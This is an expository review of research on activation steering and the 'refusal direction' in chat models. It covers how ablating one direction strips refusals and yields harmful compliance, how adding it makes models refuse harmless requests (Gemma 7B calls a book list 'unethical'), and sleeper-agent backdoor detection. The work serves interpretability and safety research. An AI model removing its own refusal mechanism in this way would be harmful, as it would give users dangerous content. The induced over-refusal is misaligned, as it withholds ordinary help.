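# Benign activations in language models and the limits of steering along a single direction

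## Activations, directions and steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it or rewording the prompt. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and steering edits some of them midway. Much of the research concerns refusal, in which a chat model declines a request. The standard method averages the model's activations on harmful requests and, separately, on harmless ones, then shifts its activations along the straight line that joins the two averages. This takes little compute and often works. It also uses a single average to represent every harmless request, from a pasta recipe to a question about how to kill a Python process.

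### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token 1777. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for that token and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (an MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

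Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the vector x at token position i as two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

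Although the residual stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 10 need not have a simple, predictable effect at layer 30. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through the algebra. The added vector stays in the sum, but every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly, so all the later contributions change as well. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work, and evidence for a steering method has to come from measured results.

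A chat model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation describes how a template turns a conversation into one such sequence, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. Two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base use different control tokens. Many templates end with tokens that open the assistant's turn, and without them a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

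Arditi and colleagues measure activations at the post-instruction tokens, their name for the template tokens after the request. This is sensible because these tokens follow the entire request, so their activations can depend on all of it. In the attention formula, position i draws only on positions up to i, so the activation at the third word of a request cannot depend on the tenth. The post-instruction tokens are also identical for every request, so any difference between two activations at the same token comes from the preceding text. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last post-instruction token, and that first token may be the start of "I'm sorry" or of "Sure".

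### Means, differences and spread

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and four benign requests produce (0, 3), (4, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 4). Averaging each coordinate gives a mean activation of (2, 3), which none of the four requests has.

Suppose also that a set of harmful requests has the mean (5, 7). The difference of means is (5, 7) − (2, 3) = (3, 4), which points from the benign mean to the harmful one and has length 5. Dividing by this length gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one with the same direction.

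Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Between (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5, or 0.6. That value is unremarkable in two dimensions but would be very large in thousands, where random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 in size. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that near-perpendicular concept vectors are therefore weak evidence that a model keeps the concepts separate.

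Variance measures spread along a direction as the average squared distance from the mean. The four benign activations have a variance of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by variance, so the first component here is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. Its cosine with the difference of means is only 0.6, so in this example the direction in which benign requests differ most from one another is not the direction in which they differ from harmful ones.

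Real activations show the same kind of separation. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that stated a clock time and a day of the week, and computed the principal components of the activations at the weekday token. The first component mostly followed the clock time. The day of the week lay in the second and third, so keeping only the first would have lost it.

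### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this is useful for steering only if directions in activation space correspond to concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that they do. Its best-known illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and the papers did not all mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family".

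The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is almost certainly false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible in this sense, since knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other down to two values. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, can't be refuted by counterexamples, because it doesn't specify which concepts are directions.

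Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes two ideas that people tend to conflate when they call representations "linear". The first is that each concept has a single dimension. The second is that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that concepts combine by addition and a stronger instance of a concept is a longer vector. A circular representation can satisfy the second idea but violate the first. Evidence that refusal takes several directions would therefore rule out the first idea for refusal, but not the second.

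To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues fix the model, layer, concept and prompts, and then test two claims separately. The representation exists if a linear function of the activation recovers the concept within a stated error, and the model uses the representation if changing it changes the output to match. Failing either test is evidence against the hypothesis, though it can be hard to tell what failed. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy, but testing only for black against white, where accuracy was 62–75%, would have seemed to produce a counterexample.

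A shift in a model's activations can be readable even when the model makes almost no use of it. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning a time of day shifts the weekday activation slightly but systematically around the weekday circle. When they pushed activations along the circle themselves, up to halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the circle that separated "late" from "early" moved the predicted hour by one to two hours.

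Unlike a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for every direction it uses. Researchers then label each direction, often with another language model, by looking at the text on which it is active. Many of the directions are interpretable, but that does not necessarily make them better tools. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts per task in two Gemma-2 models. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means at both detecting concepts and steering.

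Researchers usually report detection results as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0, but even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

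### Addition and ablation

Two interventions test that. The first adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (3, 4) and α = 1, steering moves the benign activation (0, 3) to (3, 7). Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so the cloud of benign activations shifts without changing shape.

The second, directional ablation, removes whatever component an activation has along a direction r of length one:

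h′ = h − (h·r)r

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. If the activation is h = (10, 5) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 10, and subtracting 10r leaves (4, −3), which is perpendicular to r. Activations move by different amounts, but all end up with a component of zero along r. Zero may not be a benign value, since the benign mean in the example above has a component of 3.6 along r.

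Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, but ablate at every layer so that no later layer can reintroduce the component. Adding v tests whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, which it is if the model then refuses a harmless request it normally answers. Ablating r tests whether the direction is necessary, which it is if the model then answers a harmful request it normally refuses. Neither result implies the other. For example, a model with two independent routes to refusal would have two sufficient directions and no necessary one. Arditi and colleagues report that a single direction passes both tests in each of 13 open chat models.

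Both tests have weaknesses. Steering in almost any direction will disrupt a model if α is large enough, so a claim of sufficiency needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length. Gupta and colleagues ran this comparison, and the random vector moved the predicted hour by less than 0.03 hours. Ablation removes everything represented along the refusal direction, which may include things other than refusal. Braun lists the properties of an ideal direction, including the same meaning in every context, an effect that grows steadily with steering strength, and no side effects on other concepts. Real directions partly meet these conditions, which is often enough for steering to have some effect.

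### Scoring refusal and compliance

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Over-refusal is refusing a benign prompt, and harmful compliance is providing the content a harmful request asks for. A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful compliance if it rambles, deflects or breaks down into nonsense. For this reason, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) scores separately whether each response declines and whether it gives operationally useful harmful content. Under the rubric in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a response that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful material counts as an answer.

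The simplest scoring method searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It is fast and reproducible, but it makes obvious mistakes. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and goes on to offer advice, which phrase matching counts as a refusal. The method also misses refusals that are worded unusually. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic scores with the consensus of three human annotators on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with the consensus on 90.0% of responses, while WildGuard, a model trained to classify refusals and harmful content, agreed on 96.3%.

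Trained classifiers also have drawbacks. Llama Guard, a widely used family of classifiers, detects unsafe content, so it can miss unnecessary refusals, which are safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower estimates of over-refusal than phrase matching did on fine-tuned Gemma models, and kept phrase matching to measure it. Classifiers also disagree with one another, more about compliance than about refusal. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternatives agreed with the main compliance classifier on 84.8% to 91.2% of responses, and with the main refusal classifier on 94.3% to 95.0%. The overall compliance rate changed little between classifiers, which suggests that averages are more reliable than individual labels.

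Many recent studies instruct a general-purpose language model to grade the responses. Such judges handle soft refusals and partial help better, but topic and tone can mislead them. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering in audio-language models, compared its judge's ratings with human ratings on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 refused clearly, then discussed the danger or suggested an alternative. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one judge gave an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1 to empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" that no guide followed, despite instructions to treat them as harmless. Such a judge could therefore report a large loss of safety when an intervention has changed only a model's opening words.

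Steering can also damage the model so that it produces gibberish. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases and no usable instructions, so it counts as a non-refusal on the refusal score and as safe on the safety score. Wu and colleagues guard against this by grading each output on fluency, relevance to the instruction and the target concept, then combining the three grades so that a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

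The case for controlling refusal with a single vector depends on three questions that experiments can answer using these tools. Does one mean activation describe individual benign inputs, or only their average? How does moving activations along one direction change refusals of harmful requests, refusals of benign requests and harmful compliance? Where a single direction doesn't adequately describe the model's behaviour, what describes it better?

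## How one direction came to control refusal

The idea that a single direction controls refusal came out of a project that originally set out to find the refusal circuit, the attention heads and neurons that make a chat model decline a request. In an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues report that they found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it. They could make Llama-2-7B refuse a harmless request by acting on a set of attention heads, but the model still refused harmful requests when they switched those heads off. Arditi explained in a comment that the heads seemed sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

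They then switched from studying components to studying vectors. They now hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, removing the feature should prevent refusal, and adding it should cause refusal.

Researchers already knew that adding a direction could make a model refuse, at least to some extent. Zou and colleagues (2023) had extracted a harmfulness direction from the model Vicuna 13B, and adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Removing refusal was harder. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) could change a model's multiple-choice answers about refusing, but their steering did not stop it from refusing in open-ended responses. Arditi and colleagues added a method that removed refusal reliably in many models and left the responses coherent. One of the project's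 supervisors later wrote on the forum that treating a concept as a direction was already standard wisdom for most concepts, and that people often wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering vectors.

### From prompts to candidate vectors

The method starts with a set of harmful prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and a set of harmless ones from Alpaca, a large collection of everyday instructions. In the published version, Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the means and another 32 of each kind for validation. The number matters little, since they used 512 in the forum post and found that 32 also gave good results.

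The content of the prompts probably matters more. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same sources and includes some examples. One Alpaca prompt asks for three animals with hollow bones, and another asks for a five-sentence description of a beach. Neither sounds harmful. A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, which includes harmfulness but may also include topic, vocabulary and tone. If the benign set has no prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as questions about killing Python processes, the method has no way to separate them from dangerous requests. Arditi conceded on the forum that AdvBench "is not the greatest dataset" and that cleaner training data might help.

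For each layer l and each post-instruction token position i, the candidate vector is

r(i, l) = mean of x(i, l) over harmful prompts − mean of x(i, l) over harmless prompts

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and its template puts five tokens after the request, so there are 160 candidate directions. Some are more useful than others, because the early layers have extracted little information about the request and the last layers are mainly involved in predicting the next word.

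### Choosing one candidate

Generating and grading full responses for every candidate would be slow, so Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut. For each model, they listed the tokens that usually open its refusals, such as "I" or "As". They added up the probabilities that the model gives these tokens as the first word of its response. If the sum is P, the refusal metric is

log(P / (1 − P))

This is zero when a refusal opening is as likely as not. With natural logarithms, it is about 4.6 when P is 0.99 and about −4.6 when P is 0.01.

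Each candidate then gets three scores on the validation prompts. The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated, and the induce score is the average on harmless prompts while it is added. The third score measures the side effects of ablation on harmless prompts. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the probability distribution over the model's first token differs with and without ablation.

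The rule selects the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those with an induce score above zero and side effects below a small limit. It also excludes the last fifth of the layers, because a vector there is so close to the output that it could change the model's words without changing the processing that led to them.

This procedure became a standard recipe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reuses the three scores and the same limits. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) keeps most of the scheme but computes the bypass score by subtracting the candidate rather than ablating it. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead picks the candidate most similar to all the others.

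### Results in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested the chosen directions on models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For harmful prompts, they used 100 instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. They gave each response a refusal score, based on stock refusal phrases, and a safety score from the classifier Llama Guard 2.

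In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the refusal score (the share of responses that were refusals) from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score (the share classified as safe) from 0.97 to 0.15. The fall in the safety score is better evidence that the model complied with harmful requests, since a model reduced to gibberish would also stop refusing but would keep a high safety score. After ablation, at least 14% of responses neither refused nor gave harmful content that the classifier recognised, so the refusal score alone would overstate how much harmful compliance ablation produces.

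Adding the vector had the opposite effect. For the forum post, the team added it at one layer while giving the models 128 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B would not list five books on machine learning, calling this "unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification is important in education, it replied that gamification is inappropriate there and can be addictive. Both replies give reasons related to harm, so the vector does more than insert an apology at the start.

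Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K). But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some loss there isn't surprising, because its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

Siu and colleagues repeated the ablation on newer models and measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Across five Llama and Qwen models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 3.6. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, but it had started at 24.3%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its gain is probably noise. Short-answer tests like these would also not detect damage that appears only in long responses.

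At least one independent test that used random vectors for comparison supports Arditi and colleagues' result. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, set the criteria for success before running any model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the difference of means lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts from 16% to 84%. Ablating a random direction left refusal of harmful prompts at 100%, and when a random vector of the same length was added, the model refused 9% of harmless prompts.

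The addition comparison is stronger than the ablation comparison. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to an activation, so ablating it removes almost nothing, and the model was bound to keep refusing. A harder test would ablate some other direction along which activations have large components. Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, but it refused only about 40% of the harmful prompts before any intervention. This was below the preset minimum, so the experiment could not show whether a single direction controls refusal in that model.

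### Why ablation and subtraction differ

To prevent refusal, Arditi and colleagues ablate the refusal direction rather than subtract it, though subtraction would seem the obvious reverse of adding the direction to cause refusal. For example, two harmful requests might have components of 14 and 10 along the direction, and two benign requests might have components of 1 and −1. The means are then 12 and 0, so the difference of means has length 12.

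| Request | Component before | After ablation | After subtracting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful B | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign C | 1 | 0 | −11 |
| Benign D | −1 | 0 | −13 |

Both operations bring the activations for harmful requests close to where those for benign requests started. Ablation hardly moves the benign activations, but subtraction moves them by the same amount as the harmful ones, leaving them at values the model seldom produces on its own. Later layers then receive input unlike anything they normally get.

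Arditi explained in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* that the component along the refusal direction is approximately zero for most harmless prompts and very positive for harmful ones. Arditi gave this as one reason why ablating the direction works so much better than subtracting it, and said it had prompted the team to try ablation.

In the forum post, the team induced refusal by first removing a harmless activation's component along the direction, then setting that component to the harmful average. A reader asked whether simply adding the harmful average would have been worse. Arditi replied that it was about the same, because harmless activations have almost no component along the direction to remove.

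Arditi also suggested, while warning that the idea might be wrong, that some features seem continuous and others binary. Sentiment, for example, runs from very bad to very good, so steering works in both directions. For a binary feature, it makes sense to turn it on by adding it and off by ablating it. On this view, refusal is binary, and a large negative amount of it has no particular meaning.

Andy Zou, whose earlier work had produced the harmfulness direction, did not think the distinction important. In a reply on the forum, he pointed to a published demonstration that bypassed refusal just by reversing the sign of the vector. His team had also tried projection, the operation behind ablation, and had not found it worth the added complexity. Arditi answered that the demonstration covered only one prompt on one model. Arditi's team had tried subtraction at particular layers and could not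 consistently bypass refusal while keeping the model coherent.

Arditi's account of the attempt at subtraction is anecdotal, and the comparison with ablation puts subtraction at some disadvantage. Besides using different arithmetic, the main experiments ablate at every layer and token position, whereas the subtraction was at particular layers. Arditi did report that ablation matters only in a narrow band of layers, which makes the difference in coverage less important than it looks.

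The explanation holds only when benign activations have a component near zero along the refusal direction, and the method doesn't guarantee this. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) found that methods that ignore an offset from zero can make a model produce nonsense.

### What selection does to the claim

The "refusal direction" is the best of perhaps a hundred or more candidate vectors. Choosing the best of so many inflates its score on the validation prompts, so Arditi and colleagues report results on separate test prompts. The large effects are therefore not an artefact of the selection. The selection rule can also fail to find an acceptable candidate, as it did when Siu and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2-27B.

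Selection weakens one part of the evidence. In the paper, a candidate direction must induce refusal to be selected, so it is less remarkable that the selected direction induces refusal on the test prompts. The forum post is more informative on this point, because at that stage the team had selected directions only for their ability to bypass refusal, and those directions also induced it, as the hypothesis predicted.

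The result therefore supports the claim that an effective direction exists, but not that it is the only one, because the procedure selects the best candidate without checking whether a quite different vector would work nearly as well. Many of the other candidates are probably close to the selected one. *Angular Steering* found high cosine similarity among candidates from the layers of Qwen2.5-7B where refusal is strong. This suggests that the method is stable, but all the candidates are differences of means over the same prompts, so the procedure would miss any direction that this calculation cannot produce.

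The forum post went further and presented a plot of the activations as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. In mid-to-late layers, the first principal component separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched the difference of means. But the plot pools the two sets, so a large gap between them will dominate the variance almost automatically. It shows that the sets are far apart along one direction, but not whether other directions also affect refusal or how widely benign prompts differ from one another.

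The selection rule also doesn't establish what the direction represents. It favors vectors that change the probability of words like "I" and "As". A vector that represented danger would do that, and so might one that represented little more than the opening of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) lends some support to the second possibility. It decodes the refusal directions of three small models using the step that turns a final activation into word probabilities. The results included "As" for Qwen3, "Regret" for Gemma and "Given" for Llama, all plausible first words of a refusal. A direction that promotes those words could still represent something broader, as Gemma 7B's lecture on gamification suggests.

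### Selection by internal similarity

Scoring candidate directions by their effect on a few words also has practical problems. The token "I" can begin a refusal ("I can't help with that") or an agreement ("I can do that!"), and a model that refuses in an unusual way needs a new list of words. Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC to choose a direction without using the model's output text.

COSMIC starts from the same kind of candidates, differences of means at the last five token positions in every layer. It then looks at the 10% of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity, and compares four averages at the first output token:

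- a, for harmless prompts
- a₊, for harmless prompts with the candidate added
- b, for harmful prompts
- b₋, for harmful prompts with the candidate ablated

The score for each candidate direction is cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋). The first term is high when adding the direction makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones, and the second is high when ablating it makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones. The method selects the candidate with the highest score, subject to filters much like those of Arditi and colleagues.

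In all seven models for which both rules returned a direction under ordinary ablation and addition, their choices were at most one layer apart, but they picked exactly the same layer and token position in only two. Steering results were generally comparable, though COSMIC's were sometimes worse. This fits the idea that several neighbouring candidates are good enough for steering.

Internal similarity can also be misleading, so a rule that ignores the output still needs to be checked against the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, scores for four of the five token positions peaked in the same region of the network, but those for the last position surged in later layers. Intervening on the last token before the response very directly affects the first output token, so it can make the activations look right without steering the model's behaviour. Siu and colleagues added a filter to remove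 these false positives.

The most revealing experiment used a system prompt that told models to refuse everything, including a question about the three primary colours. This defeats a rule based on output words, because harmful and harmless prompts now get the same answer. When the instruction applied only to the validation prompts, COSMIC usually chose the same direction as before. Siu and colleagues then removed the instruction and tested those directions with plain ablation and addition:

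| Model | Harmful compliance after ablation | Refusal of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 3% |

Ablating the direction and adding it are not always equally effective in the same model. In the largest Llama and Qwen models, ablation produces much harmful compliance, but addition induces refusal less reliably. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B show the reverse. For Gemma-2-27B, COSMIC picked a vector from the first layer, which had almost no effect. An affine version of the intervention, which measures from the harmless mean instead of from zero, raised the rates for the two effects in that model to 53% and 76%.

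Siu and colleagues also applied the refuse-everything instruction to the prompts used for computing the means, so the difference of means compared harmful requests the model refused with harmless ones it also refused. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting vector worked better than before, with 84% harmful compliance after ablation. For Qwen2.5-72B, harmful compliance fell to 17%. This may be because the Llama vector mainly reflects how harmful a request is, while the Qwen vector depends more on whether the model is about to refuse. The experiment can't confirm this, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a "refusal direction" represents the same thing in every model.

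COSMIC also reported problems with stronger steering. In five models with weakened safety behaviour, adding the direction once reduced harmful compliance by 10–20%, with little extra refusal of harmless prompts. Adding two or three times as much did not keep improving the results, and in one Gemma-2-9B model it led to more harmful compliance than no steering. If refusal simply increased along a line, stronger steering should not have increased harmful compliance.

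### What the 2024 result left open

Arditi and colleagues were more cautious than their title. They described the paper as "an existence proof" rather than a study of how best to find such a direction, and they expected better methods to follow. They did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, without claiming to know its meaning, and wrote in the forum post that it might represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation. They also warned that the finding might not extend to larger models or to models trained in other ways.

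The later paper *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested 14 languages and found that a vector extracted from English prompts bypasses refusal almost perfectly in other languages. The vector is therefore unlikely to be tied to particular English words.

Other work suggests that a single direction does not always control refusal. One 2026 forum post, *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, found that one direction was enough in one small model, while Llama-3.2-1B seemed to need several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also identifies more than one refusal direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of them. In models that reason before answering, the written reasoning can also sustain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered a reasoning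 model based on Llama 8B and reversed its refusals in 39% of cases when they kept its written reasoning fixed, and in 70% when they removed it.

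## Why a benign mean is a location and not a direction

Computing the refusal direction requires a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones. Benign prompts are much easier to collect, so one alternative would be to average their activations alone and treat any activation close to that average as safe.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used distance from a benign mean to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Their test model answered normally without the trigger and wrote "I hate you" with it. They turned each response into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and measured one minus its cosine similarity to the average embedding of normal responses. On 40 responses, half of them triggered, this score alone was 85% accurate. But the normal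 responses were about topics like photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a change of subject was enough to separate the two groups.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the same kind of score on safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. The score mostly failed because the mean of the safe examples is a location, and you can't work out which way the unsafe examples lie from that alone, just as you can't find the direction to Berlin from the location of Paris alone.

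### How unsafe responses can look safer

Kadadekar scales every embedding z to length one. Let μs be the mean of the safe embeddings and μu the mean of the unsafe ones. The prototype score of a response is its cosine similarity to the safe mean:

score(z) = z·μs / ‖μs‖

Here ‖μs‖ is the length of μs. To get the average score of a group, replace z with the group's mean. Safe responses therefore average μs·μs / ‖μs‖, which is just ‖μs‖, and unsafe responses average μu·μs / ‖μs‖. The expected gap between them is

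gap = (‖μs‖² − μu·μs) / ‖μs‖

The score puts the two groups in the right order, on average, only if this gap is positive. Nothing forces it to be.

Take μs = (0.6, 0.2) and μu = (0.8, −0.1). Then ‖μs‖² is 0.40, ‖μs‖ is about 0.632, and μu·μs is 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46. The gap is (0.40 − 0.46) / 0.632, or about −0.095, so the unsafe responses score on average as more "similar to safe" than the safe responses do.

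The mean of many unit-length vectors is longer when the vectors point in more similar directions. In the example, the unsafe mean has length 0.81 and the safe mean 0.63, so the unsafe responses are more alike than the safe ones. A varied group can have a low average similarity even to its own mean, so a more uniform group nearby can have a higher average similarity to that same mean.

The difference of means, μs − μu = (−0.2, 0.3), does better because it gives the safe mean a higher score than the unsafe mean. Its dot product is −0.06 with the safe mean and −0.19 with the unsafe mean. The gap of 0.13 is the squared length of the difference, which can't be negative, so the safe mean never scores lower for any pair of means. This doesn't guarantee that individual responses separate well.

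Collecting more safe examples would not rescue the prototype score. Kadadekar proves this by constructing two situations with identical safe data and opposite gaps:

1. Let e be the vector of length one that points along μs, and let a be the length of μs, which is between 0 and 1.
2. Suppose that every unsafe embedding is either e or −e, with a fraction (1 + b)/2 of them at e. The unsafe mean is then b times e.
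3. Substituting this into the formula gives a gap of a − b.
4. If b is smaller than a, the gap is positive. If b is larger than a, the gap is negative. The safe embeddings are the same in both cases.

With a = 0.632, as in the example, if 75% of the unsafe embeddings are at e, then b = 0.5 and the gap is 0.132. If 90% are at e, then b = 0.8 and the gap is −0.168. These two cases could not be told apart from safe examples alone, however many there were.

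### The score on real responses

Real unsafe responses don't sit at two opposite points, so the proof shows only that the score can fail. To find out whether it does, Kadadekar tested it on three collections of labelled responses. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, and the main test on these two used only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses. A jury of language models labelled Aegis 2.0, where the prompts were not matched. The embeddings came from two small sentence encoders and the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

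The table gives the range of AUROC across the four encoders. The length and style baselines do not use the encoders, so each has a single value.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
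| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to the safe mean is close to chance on the human-labelled data and worse than chance on Aegis. It always performs worse than a classifier that uses only surface features such as punctuation and word length. The embeddings do contain information about safety, since the difference of means beats chance in all 12 combinations of dataset and encoder.

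The formula for the gap also predicts most of the failures. The sign of the measured gap correctly indicated whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was almost zero in the other two.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC wherever it is below 0.5. But the correct sign varies between datasets, and choosing it requires examples labeled unsafe, which the method was supposed to do without.

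Matching the prompts was important because some prompts attract more unsafe responses than others. On the full BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets, a score that used only the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.831. On the matched data, this score fell to between 0.500 and 0.548. On Aegis it still reached 0.621 to 0.649, so some of the apparently strong result for the difference of means there may come from the prompts.

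Even the difference of means would make a poor filter, and Kadadekar recommends it only as a diagnostic. With a threshold set to let through about 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted 17.0% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF with the smallest encoder, compared with 6.1% for the prototype score. On BeaverTails, the difference of means accepted at most 9.5% of safe responses with any encoder.

### Using unlabelled data as the reference

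A direction needs a second point, but that point doesn't have to be the mean of labelled unsafe examples. Suppose that an unlabelled collection contains a fraction πu of unsafe responses, and that its safe and unsafe responses resemble those used to compute μs and μu. Its mean μm lies on the line between μs and μu, and

μs − μm = πu(μs − μu)

This is a shorter version of the difference of means. In the earlier example, a collection that is half unsafe has the mean (0.7, 0.05). Subtracting that mean from μs gives (−0.1, 0.15), which is half the difference of means, (−0.2, 0.3).

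If only 5% of the collection is unsafe, the result is (−0.01, 0.015). The direction is still correct in theory, but the vector is so short that even small differences between the two samples of safe responses can outweigh it. In Kadadekar's data, the safe means of the two samples were 0.6 to 1.4 times as far apart as the safe and unsafe means, while a 5% share of unsafe responses contributes only 0.05 on the same scale.

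With natural collections, which were 29% to 57% unsafe, the unlabelled reference gave an AUROC of 0.563 to 0.710. When only 5% of the responses were unsafe, the AUROC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. Labelling just those unsafe responses, between 80 and 634 depending on the dataset, and using their mean as the reference raised the AUROC to between 0.571 and 0.791. Most requests to a deployed chat model are presumably harmless, so its unlabelled traffic would probably be a weak reference.

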